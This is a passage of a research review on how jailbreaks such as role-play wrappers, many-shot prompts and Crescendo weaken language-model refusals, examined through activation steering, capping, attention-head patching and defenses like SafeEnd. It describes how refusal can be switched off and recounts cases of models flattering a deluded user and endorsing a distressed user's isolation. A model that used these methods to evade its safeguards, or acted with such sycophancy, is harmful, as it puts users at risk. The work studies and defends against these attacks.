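Chowdhury and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly, at the assistant-start tokens of a single layer, without changing the prompt. In a "repair", they added the missing contrast, p − w, to the activations for wrapped harmful requests. In the example above, this is (3, 3.5). At the best layer and strength, Llama refused every request in all four wrappers. They also did the reverse, removing the projection on p from the activations for plain harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a model stopped refusing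 96.8% of the requests it had refused before.

This is the two-way test that the causal claim needs, since refusals came back with the role-play still in the prompt and disappeared without any role-play. It has three weaknesses:

- The researchers built the directions from the same requests they tested them on, and reported the strongest result from many layers and strengths. They call these sweeps exploratory.
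- The best removal results used strengths of 2 to 3. A strength of 1 deletes the component along p, and anything higher reverses it, which is a bigger change than a wrapper that only weakens the contrast would make.
- The missing contrast may work like any strong push towards refusal, so a restored refusal doesn't prove that the edit undid what the wrapper had done.

The repair also failed in some cases. It raised Qwen3's refusal rate by 99.2 points with the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 points with the military one.

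The researchers also edited activations to undo the effect of single parts of the wrapper. They averaged the activations with and without a part, then pushed the activations for prompts containing it towards the average without it. For prompts with a scenario and suffix but no persona, undoing the scenario lowered harmful answers by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. In the full wrapper, undoing the persona lowered them by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and had no effect in the two Qwen models.

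These edits used 2 to 4 times the average difference, and undoing the scenario also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The activations at these tokens clearly influence whether the model refuses, but the edits didn't restore its ability to refuse selectively.

### Three attention heads in Llama

State replacement does not require choosing an intervention strength. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to look for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry the effect of the security-exercise wrapper on AdvBench requests. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and gather different information from earlier tokens. The researchers ran a request with and without the wrapper, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the run without it into the run with it.

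Copying the outputs of three heads in layer 15 (heads 4, 5 and 7, counting layers and heads from zero) lowered harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusals by 62.8. For the suffix, the MLP in layer 10 had the largest effect, at 33.3 points, followed by a group of three heads in layer 12, at 29.5.

Of three randomly chosen groups of heads in layer 15, one left harmful answers almost unchanged, one raised them by 16.3 points, and one lowered them by 37.2 points, but that last group included head 7. Replacing the output of every head in the layer had less effect than replacing the output of the three selected heads, so some of the other heads probably have the opposite effect.

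Copying in the other direction worked less well. Copying the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by 20.5 points, while the same test on the suffix heads raised them by only 1.2. The selected heads contribute to the scenario's effect but can't produce all of it by themselves.

To guard against choosing heads that only looked good by chance, the researchers put about a quarter of the request pairs in a discovery set, a quarter in a checking set and half in a reserved set. They chose the heads on 32 discovery pairs, where the edit lowered harmful answers by 81.2 points. With the heads fixed, the edit lowered harmful answers by 55.5 points on the 128 checking pairs and 56.2 points on the 258 reserved pairs. As expected, selection had inflated the discovery figure.

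At least 230 of the 258 reserved pairs had already appeared in the group's earlier analyses, which could have pointed the researchers to the right layers. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as the persistence of a fixed effect rather than an independent test. They also calculated that at least 145 of the 516 labels behind the scenario result would have to be wrong to erase it. No humans checked a representative sample of the judge's labels, but errors on that scale seem unlikely.

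It is still unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers thought the heads might distinguish carrying out an activity from analyzing it. Llama refused every sampled request for instructions to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers 53.1% to 81.2% of the time when asked to analyze the same activity. Copying head outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second lowered the rate of harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. But copying between two differently worded requests for analysis lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25.0 in another, so the heads may be sensitive to wording in general.

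Replacing the heads barely changed how often Llama refused benign requests, which would make it a much more precise edit than steering. But Llama already handled wrapped benign requests badly. The judge found only 14.3% of its unedited answers useful and 57.4% repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and labelled 31.4% harmful. The judge was given the original request without the wrapper, so it may have rated some of those answers too harshly.

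Chowdhury and colleagues have shown that these heads influence refusal, but not that they do so by changing the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

### Is the harm still represented?

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks succeed by making a model represent a harmful request as safe. They trained probes on activations at the prompt's last token in every layer to separate harmful AdvBench requests from safe rewrites, then applied the probes to seven jailbreak methods in five Llama and Vicuna models.

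In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified some jailbreaks as safe at every layer, including CodeChameleon, which recasts the request as a code-completion task, and DeepInception, which places it in nested fictional scenarios. The probes classified prompts from two automated attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last layer. The early classifications are probably unreliable, because the probes reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from around layer 10.

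A probe at the last token of the prompt may detect whether the model is going to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful, though for ordinary prompts the two are almost the same. The researchers checked which words in the model's vocabulary each probe's direction corresponds to. For two of the three kinds of probe, the safe end corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end to words such as "cannot" and "Sorry".

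This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that the refusal signal appears at the tokens after the user's instruction. Removing those template tokens cut refusals of harmful requests from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B. The tokens seem to help the model refuse requests it recognizes as harmful.

If that is right, He and colleagues' "safe" readings and Chowdhury and colleagues' low refusal transfer could be the same observation. The main difference is that Chowdhury and colleagues also read the request tokens, where they found the contrast mostly intact. The same applies to many-shot prompts, since Chen and colleagues recorded the final token when they found activations moving to the benign side. That movement might show that the model was about to answer rather than that it had stopped representing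 the request as harmful.

Token position probably can't reconcile all of these results. Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers leave the harmful request in plain words, but an attack that disguises the request as code may prevent the model from recognizing the harm. *HARC* is consistent with this difference, since DAN suppressed only the refusal signal and CodeAttack also suppressed the harmfulness signal. Neither token position nor disguise accounts for Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo readings, which came from the tokens of the answer.

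Researchers could test the explanation for role-play by training one probe on the request tokens of plain prompts and another on the assistant-start tokens, then running both on the same wrapped prompts. Retention and transfer are averages over groups of requests, so high retention doesn't guarantee that a probe would flag any particular wrapped request. The probe would also have to avoid flagging benign requests in the same wrapper. If the request-token probe met both conditions, a developer could use it to catch these jailbreaks even when the activations just before the answer look harmless.

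## Interventions that push activations or hold them in place

Chowdhury and colleagues repaired role-play states using directions built from the same requests they tested. The Assistant Axis allows a stricter test because Lu and colleagues built it from characters answering ordinary questions. If pushing activations along it changes how a model handles harmful requests, that can't be because the researchers fitted the direction to those requests.

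### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activations at one middle layer, at every token. They scaled the strength to the average length of an activation at that layer in real conversations, to make it comparable between models.

The first experiment tested whether the axis controls how easily a model gives up its identity. It used 50 roles near the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, which a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions such as "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer came from the assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

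Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. Llama did so most often, and its new identities were split evenly between human and nonhuman. Gemma's were more often nonhuman, while Qwen's were more often human, with invented life stories. In the role of an economist, the unsteered Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, but the steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

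Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma switched to theatrical, mystical prose, so the far end of the axis doesn't correspond to one character. This is expected because the direction averages over hundreds of roles. Some of the strangest output may also come from activations that no real text would produce.

The researchers then steered the models on the 1,100 persona jailbreaks described earlier. Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The model usually still answered the question and gave harmless advice. In one example, Llama was asked to play an author who wants women kept subordinate and say how institutions should accommodate women's supposed limitations. Without steering, it proposed laws giving husbands authority over their wives, but with steering it proposed training programs and measures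 against bias.

On these prompts, the axis mostly controls what kind of advice the model gives and has only a small effect on whether it refuses. This matters for the claim that context weakens refusals by moving a model off the axis, since moving it back restores few refusals.

Lu and colleagues report the effect of steering away from the assistant only for prompts that already contained a jailbreak. On those prompts, steering raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly before the output started to degrade. The jailbreaks may already have moved the models most of the way, or they may work mainly through something other than the axis. Steering away from the assistant on plain harmful requests would be more informative. Those requests drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time, and that rate should rise sharply under steering if the axis matters for refusals.

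### A floor under the projection

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, including those that are already assistant-like. Activation capping changes an activation only when its projection on the axis is too low. At each chosen layer, Lu and colleagues replace the activation h according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis as a unit vector, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed.

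Suppose the axis v is (0.8, 0.6) and the threshold τ is 5. The activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2, which is 3 below τ, so the rule adds 3v. This gives (3.4, 3.8), whose projection is 5. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, which is already above τ, so the rule leaves it unchanged. The rule never changes the part of an activation at right angles to the axis, so in principle the content of the answer can stay the same.

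To choose τ, the researchers took the projections of 912,000 responses from their mapping work and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving ability. They report that the default assistant's average projection also lies near the 25th percentile. This is odd because the assistant is at the high end of the axis, so its average should be above most role-played responses. The researchers may have counted percentiles from the assistant end.

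Wherever the count starts, the floor is close to the assistant's average. Many ordinary answers must then fall below it, perhaps about half if the projections are spread evenly around the average. The cap therefore probably acts often in normal use, more like gentle steering than a safeguard that takes effect only when the model drifts.

Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several neighboring layers at once. After trying different depths and numbers of layers, they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These settings reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%.

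They checked for lost ability with four benchmarks:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, which tests general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8K, which tests school mathematics (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence (171 problems)

Overall performance did not fall, and a few settings slightly improved some scores. The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected the cap might damage softer skills.

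The 60% reduction is relative. Given the jailbreaks' success rate without capping, they must still have worked on roughly a quarter to a third of prompts with capping, compared with a baseline below 5% without a persona. Either capping didn't fully undo the movement along the axis, or much of the jailbreaks' effect doesn't depend on that movement.

The researchers also chose the best setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report results on, so the results are probably a little optimistic. None of the four benchmarks contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't test whether capping makes a model refuse too much. The first principal component worked about as well as the axis, but the two vectors are similar, so a floor on an unrelated direction would be a better control.

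This is still the most direct evidence that movement along the axis contributes to harmful answers. Changing only one component of the activations at a few layers eliminated more than half of the harmful answers, even though the jailbreak stayed in the prompt.

### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also replayed a few complete conversations with the cap on, reusing the original user messages, which a person or another language model had written.

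In one conversation, Qwen acted as a broker of illegal financial information. With capping, it still took on the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. A model can therefore play a character without giving the harmful answers the character would give.

In another conversation, a user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user kept objecting to the hedging. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told them they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behavior.

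The other two conversations involved users in distress:

- One user told Qwen that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen gradually presented itself as their only companion, supported a plan to live off-grid, and missed a possible hint at suicide. With capping, it still offered comfort but suggested contact with other people.
- Another user grew attached to Llama and eventually wanted to leave the world behind, which Llama endorsed. With capping, Llama recognized signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek support from others.

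Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to handle such situations. Each example is a single conversation, and the researchers used these examples to confirm their choice of capping setting. The user's messages were fixed, so the replays don't show how a real user would have reacted to a more careful model. In the last three conversations, the user asked for nothing a model would normally refuse, so these examples show that persona drift can cause harm in ways other than weakening refusals.

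The activation curves from the replays show the projection at a middle layer, around layer 32 in Qwen, but the cap acts on layers 46 to 53. A layer receives information only from earlier layers, so the cap can't directly change the plotted activations. It changes the words the model writes, and the middle layer then processes those words. The projections are therefore higher in the capped replays because the text is more assistant-like, and any method that improved the replies should raise them too.

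### The angle between the assistant and refusal

The steering results suggest that refusal is not simply located at the assistant end of the axis. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested the geometry directly by comparing three directions at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the refusal direction, an Assistant Axis, and the "compliant persona" direction they used for steering.

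| Cosine similarity at layer 20, from Zhong and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis and refusal direction | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant persona and refusal direction | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |

The first row corresponds to angles of about 97 degrees in Llama and 93 in Qwen, so the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction are nearly perpendicular. Moving an activation 10 units towards the assistant end would lower its projection on the refusal direction by 1.2 in Llama and 0.6 in Qwen, whereas the projection should rise if refusals lay at that end. Qwen's figure is barely distinguishable from chance, since cosines with a random vector reached 0.042 in absolute value.

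The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhong and Li built their axis from 88 traits rather than 275 roles, and they used smaller models than Lu and colleagues did. They read the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt and the axis over the tokens of the response, and signals at the two positions can differ. Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can also affect each other in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

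Still, the result makes sense given how researchers build the two directions. The refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests to the same assistant, while the Assistant Axis separates the assistant from other characters answering the same questions. The assistant is the same character whether it refuses to help with a weapon or helps with a spreadsheet, so it should sit at a similar point on the axis in both cases.

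The idea that refusals sit at the assistant end can be true only in a weaker form. A model might recognize a harmful request in any character but refuse mainly when it is the assistant. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that steering towards the assistant makes answers safer without adding many refusals. If so, changing the persona should be able to switch off refusals without changing the refusal direction.

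### Steering a compliant persona

Zhong and Li tested that prediction. To build the compliant direction, they gave each model eight system prompts that told it to share everything it knows and eight that told it to withhold information. They averaged each group's activations at the last prompt token and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

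They sorted the answers into three categories. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the start. It counted as a bypass if it was not a refusal and either the StrongREJECT judge or Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful. They labelled everything else degenerate.

In some runs, they also projected the compliant component out of the activations at a single layer. Each cell below gives the percentages of refusals, bypasses and degenerate answers, in that order.

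| Condition, from Zhong and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
| Compliant steering at layer 20 | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Steering, component removed at layer 18 | 1.9 / 46.0 / 52.1 | 28.1 / 40.9 / 31.0 |
| Steering, component removed at layer 20 | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Steering, component removed at layer 22 | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
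| Steering, component removed at layer 24 | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3 | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9 |
| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |

Steering cut Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the steered answers were degenerate, so fewer than half were harmful. Even those contained little usable detail. GPT-4o rated the amount of harmful information in each answer from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.61.

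"Degenerate" is a leftover category, so these answers need not be gibberish. Unsteered Qwen had 25.9% of its answers in this category, and an unsteered chat model rarely writes nonsense. The steered models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. Some of the degenerate answers were probably harmless or evasive but lacked a standard refusal phrase. Either way, steering reduced refusals much more than it increased harmful help.

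The study's main result is that removing the compliant component at layer 20 restores refusals, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this. The removal comes immediately after the steering, at the same layer and along the same direction, so it deletes whatever the steering added, along with the small amount that was already there. In the two-number example, steering (3, 4) by three units along (0.8, 0.6) gives (5.4, 5.8). Removing the component along that direction gives (−0.84, 1.12), whether we start from (5.4, 5.8) or the original (3, 4). The run does show that Llama can refuse normally without any compliant component at layer 20, but it provides little evidence about how the steering worked.

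The failure at layer 18 is just as predictable, because the removal comes before the steering. The runs at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Refusals in Llama recovered to 85.9% when the researchers removed the component at layer 22, two layers after adding it, but only to 49.8% when they removed it at layer 24. The layers in between had probably begun to turn the added component into other changes that removing it could no longer undo.

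Removing a random direction had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the added vector, so removing it leaves that vector almost unchanged. A stronger control would steer the model with a random vector of the same length and check whether it still refuses, but none of the study's 11 conditions does this.

Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction. When they added it to Llama at layer 14, the model refused only 2.6% of requests. Adding it at layer 22 instead led the model to refuse 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised this to 65.5%. They conclude that a compliant persona acts as a gate late in the network, where the model turns a refusal signal into behavior, and does not affect how the model computes that signal earlier on.

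The effect appeared in late layers partly because the researchers added the vector at layer 20, where it could affect only that layer and later ones. To learn where a persona normally has its effect, they would have had to add the vector at several layers or put a persona in the prompt.

It is also doubtful that the compliant direction represents a persona. Some of the prompts on the negative side told the model to treat every question as dangerous, to deflect, or never to answer directly. The contrast is largely between answering and refusing, so it isn't very surprising that steering towards answering reduces refusals. The compliant direction has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, but other researchers have found several distinct directions that control refusal, and this might be another.

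Zhong and Li also built directions for eight more recognizable traits, including evil, hostile and nurturing, but used only the compliant direction on harmful requests. If steering towards a hostile or nurturing character also switched off refusals, the case for a persona gate would be much stronger.

### Raising refusal while removing the role

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* kept real role-play prompts in place and changed two activation directions at once. When a detector flags a prompt as harmful, the intervention adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. It also suppresses a persona direction, which is the average change that the role-play wrapper causes in activations for harmful prompts. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, suppressing the persona direction alone did almost nothing, but doing both lowered the attack success rate from 81.5% to 17.5%.

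Amplifying the refusal direction alone wasn't enough to prevent harmful answers. With amplification, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without it, but some of them then drifted back into character and gave the harmful content anyway. In Mistral-7B, a standard transformer, amplifying refusal alone even raised the success rate of a role-play attack from 63.5% to 78.0%.

The combination worked best on Mistral with a stronger persona attack:

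| Intervention on Mistral-7B's attention output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| Amplify refusal only | 77.0% |
| Remove persona only | 96.0% |
| Both | 5.0% |

The two-direction intervention worked when applied to the attention output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. It failed when applied to the residual stream itself, where attack success was 100%. For this attack, the cosine similarity between Mistral's refusal and persona directions was 0.76 in the residual stream and −0.02 in the attention output.

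The effect of that overlap is easy to calculate. If the intervention adds a push of length α along the refusal direction and then removes the component along a persona direction with cosine c to it, the part of the push still pointing towards refusal is

α(1 − c²)

Only 42% of the push remains when c, the cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions, is 0.76, but nearly all of it remains when c is −0.02. The two directions can therefore look closely aligned or unrelated within one model, depending on where researchers measure them. The two studies also got different results in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which both tested. Zhong and Li's persona and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, while the other study's role-play directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with refusal. The studies built their persona directions differently, which may explain the gap.

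Removing the persona component left attack success nearly unchanged in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. This casts some doubt on the claim that role-play works mainly by moving a model out of its usual character, since in that case the removal should restore refusals by itself. It doesn't rule the claim out, because the role-play instruction was still in the prompt and the model could have rebuilt the persona from it while writing. Lu and colleagues' cap may have done better because it acted on 8 to 16 layers at once, at every token.

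The two-direction method does not generalize well. It reduced the success rate of a more ordinary role-play attack on Mistral only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed in RWKV-6 and in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a state-space design. The researchers calibrated it separately for each model and attack, and the 5.0% result comes from a single run.

Falcon-Mamba's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous stayed at 12.0% because the detector didn't fire on them, but the researchers had trained the detector on prompts of that kind. In tests without role-play, a simpler defense that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired worked about as well as amplifying the refusal direction.

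### A refusal appended to the prompt

Adding text can also counteract a harmful context. Chen and colleagues plotted activations moving to the benign side as harmful examples accumulate, and designed a defense called SafeEnd based on this finding. SafeEnd adds an exchange after the user's request in which a user asks how to get around system security checks and the assistant declines. The exchange is the same for every model and attack, and the defense needs no access to the model's internals.

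SafeEnd was tested against many-shot prompts with 32 harmful examples and against Crescendo, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model, from Chen and colleagues | Many-shot, before | Many-shot, after | Crescendo, before | Crescendo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
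| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

SafeEnd caused few additional refusals of safe prompts. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, a similar set, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4%, while Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a defense that retrains the model, raised Llama's rate to 28.0% on XSTest and 17.0% on OKTest. SafeEnd lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one point and added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

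Chen and colleagues explain this with their account of many-shot attacks. Harmful examples displace the activation of the request, and the safe example displaces it back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

where x is the request and each ΔZ is a change in its activation. As an account of the request itself this can't be right, because the safe example comes after the request, and later text can't change earlier activations. The example can change only what happens after it, including the state from which the model starts its answer. The researchers report no activations with the safe example in place, so whether even that state moves back towards the harmful side is unknown.

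The experiment on position suggests a simpler explanation, that a model that has apparently just refused a request may tend to refuse again. When Chen and colleagues put the safe example at the start of the prompt, many-shot attacks on Llama still succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% when it was in the middle and 4.2% when it was at the end. Dai and Patel likewise found that the examples closest to the request have the most influence. A tendency to repeat refusals would also fit the finding in *Old Habits Die Hard* that carryover between turns is strong in conversations that test refusal.

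The simpler explanation, that the model mainly follows the latest exchange, also fits the results with longer prompts better. Llama's attack success rate stayed at or below 4.2% as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. If every harmful example added an equal displacement, as Chen and colleagues propose, 256 examples would shift the activations eight times as far as 32, and one fixed refusal should eventually fail to offset them. They argue that a refusal has an unusually large effect because safety training taught the model to give many different harmful requests the same response. That is possible, but it is a less simple explanation for the flat results.

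SafeEnd also stopped Crescendo completely, although that attack has no long list of examples to counteract, so the defense does not depend on the many-shot mechanism and can't confirm it. Its robustness is uncertain because the example is fixed and public. An attacker could tell the model in advance to disregard the last exchange, and Chen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt.

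### From artificial pushes to natural context

These experiments show that certain changes to activations can make a model refuse more or less often. Concluding that natural context weakens refusals through the same changes also requires evidence that context produces those changes, at about the same size, and that refusals depend on them.

Pushing a model's activations in a random direction can weaken its refusals. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a push along the refusal direction in RWKV-6 lowered a jailbreak's success rate from 47.5% to 17.5%. A random push of the same strength at the same place raised it to 82.5%, and 97.5% of those answers were still coherent. In another test on the same model, removing the refusal direction raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it to 32.3%. Refusals can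 evidently be fragile enough that almost any disturbance affects them, so a drop in refusals after steering along one direction does not by itself show that the direction is special.

The strength of the push also matters. Zhong and Li scaled their compliant direction to the length of another vector and then multiplied it by three, but they did not compare the result with how far a real role-play prompt moves the same activations. A prompt might move them a tenth as far, or in a different direction. The study provides no evidence either way, because they never put a persona prompt in front of the harmful requests.

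Lu and colleagues' evidence is closer to natural context. They showed that conversations and persona prompts lower the projection on the axis, and that keeping the projection from falling reduces harmful answers to the same prompts. They did not run the reverse test, which would lower the projection by as much as a persona prompt does while giving the model only a plain harmful request. If persona prompts work by lowering the projection, the model should then give harmful answers about as often as it does after the persona prompt. Steering away from the assistant had only a small effect, which is a reason to doubt this prediction, but a weak one because those prompts already contained jailbreaks.

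Some evidence also suggests that role-play and compliant steering act at different places in the same model. Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of one role-play wrapper's effect in Llama-3.1-8B to three attention heads in layer 15, five layers before the one where Zhong and Li added their direction. The two studies could still be describing successive steps of one process, in which the role-play effect passes through the compliant component at layer 20. Neither group measured that component in a role-play prompt. Removing it during role-play, without any steering, would show whether the refusals come back.

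## Theories of why context moves activations

Steering and capping change activations from outside, so they can't explain why a harmful prompt would shift activations. Researchers have offered four explanations. Harmful examples may act like a brief round of training, or the model may use them as evidence about which character is speaking. A conversation may also cue a role, leading the model to represent everything in a way that suits that role. Finally, the text that would trigger a refusal may lose influence as the context grows.

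### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues propose that reading harmful examples changes a model's activations much as training on them would. Their derivation begins with real training. Fine-tuning on N harmful examples would change the weights θ to

θ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_N)

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. The gradient ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest, so subtracting it makes the answer more likely. The factor η sets the size of the step. This is an ordinary training step and is uncontroversial.

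They then turn to what a context does inside one layer, using a result from *Learning without training* (2025). Suppose the MLP's first weight matrix W receives the vector a for a token that has no context, and a′ for the same token after a context. The layer would give the second output without the context if one replaced W with

W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Chen and colleagues apply this formula once for each token of the context. The formula is exact, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and so multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa′. They describe it as a step of gradient descent, but the formula doesn't make it one, because it contains no loss or gradient and holds for any context, including a recipe or a page of refusals.

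The update also differs from token to token. Suppose W is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and a context moves a token's vector from (3, 4) to (0, 3). The updated matrix turns (3, 4) into (0, 3), but it leaves (4, −3) unchanged because that vector is at right angles to (3, 4). The context would probably move a token with the vector (4, −3) too, so that token needs its own update. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes a single change to the weights that applies to every token.

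The last step concerns the activation itself. If Z(x; θ) is the activation for request x in a model with weights θ, Chen and colleagues write the activation with the examples in the prompt as

Z*(x; θ) := Z(x; θ − (η/N)(∇L₁ + … + ∇L_N))

The symbol := means "is defined as". The claim that a context works like fine-tuning therefore enters the derivation as a definition. What follows is a first-order expansion, in which a small change in the weights changes the activation by the slope of Z multiplied by that change:

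ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)(∇Z·∇L₁ + … + ∇Z·∇L_N)

This requires η to be small and Z to be smooth near θ, as Chen and colleagues state. Under these assumptions, the derivation shows that if examples act like a small training step, they will move the activation in roughly the direction that training would. It doesn't show that examples do act like a training step, so it doesn't prove that the attacked model is "structurally isomorphic" to a fine-tuned one.

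Dividing by N causes another problem. If the examples have similar gradients, the average over 16 of them is about the same as the gradient of one, so 16 examples would move the activation no further than one does. But Chen and colleagues measured it moving further with each increase in the number of examples. Using the sum from the first formula would fix this, but 256 examples would then make a step 256 times as large, and the small-step assumption would be least plausible where Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be strongest.

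The equivalence therefore rests on an analogy with simpler models. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the main results. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, which means fitting a line to pairs of numbers, and found that their outputs closely matched those of standard methods such as gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues proved that a transformer with one attention layer and the best possible weights for such a task performs one step of a form of gradient descent, and that each added attention layer can perform another.

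A chat model might do something similar with language, but these results don't show that it does. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the weight-update formula but leaves models trained on language to later work. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes that prompting often works better than fine-tuning and tries to make gradient updates behave more like prompts, which suggests that the two are not already equivalent.

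The measured shift towards the benign side fits this explanation, but the effect of order does not. A sum of gradients is the same in any order, yet Dai and Patel found that moving the harmful examples next to the request raised compliance considerably. The position of the safe example also matters in Chen and colleagues' own defense. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, Crescendo never succeeded when the safe example came after the request, but it succeeded 55.8% of the time when the example was in the middle of the prompt and 71.5% when it was at the start. Training on one example after another could favor the later ones, but the derivation adds up all the gradients at once.

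A direct test would be to fine-tune Llama on the same 16 harmful exchanges with a small step, record the shift in the request's activation, and measure its cosine similarity to the shift that the exchanges cause when they are in the prompt.

### Inferring which character is speaking

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model learns many latent concepts in pre-training, including characters, and uses the examples in its prompt as evidence of which one applies.

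The calculation is easiest in log-odds. If p is the probability that a given character is speaking, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. By Bayes' rule, reading an example adds its evidence to the log-odds. This evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the example is if that character is speaking than if that character isn't.

Suppose a chat model starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,100 (log-odds of −7) for a character that answers harmful requests, and each harmful example adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

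| Harmful examples | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 8 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 12 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 16 | +1 | 73.1% |
| 20 | +3 | 95.3% |
| 24 | +5 | 99.3% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability rises by about 5 points over the first eight examples and by 68 points over the next eight. A developer who tested this model with only eight examples would think it nearly safe.

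Real examples seem to add less evidence as they accumulate, so Bigelow and colleagues use a term that grows more slowly than N, the number of examples. They also add a term for steering:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates, m is the steering strength and a is its effect. With b = −7, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence from N examples is √N, so the character becomes the more likely one after 49 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this threshold to 25 examples, and subtracting 2 raises it to 81.

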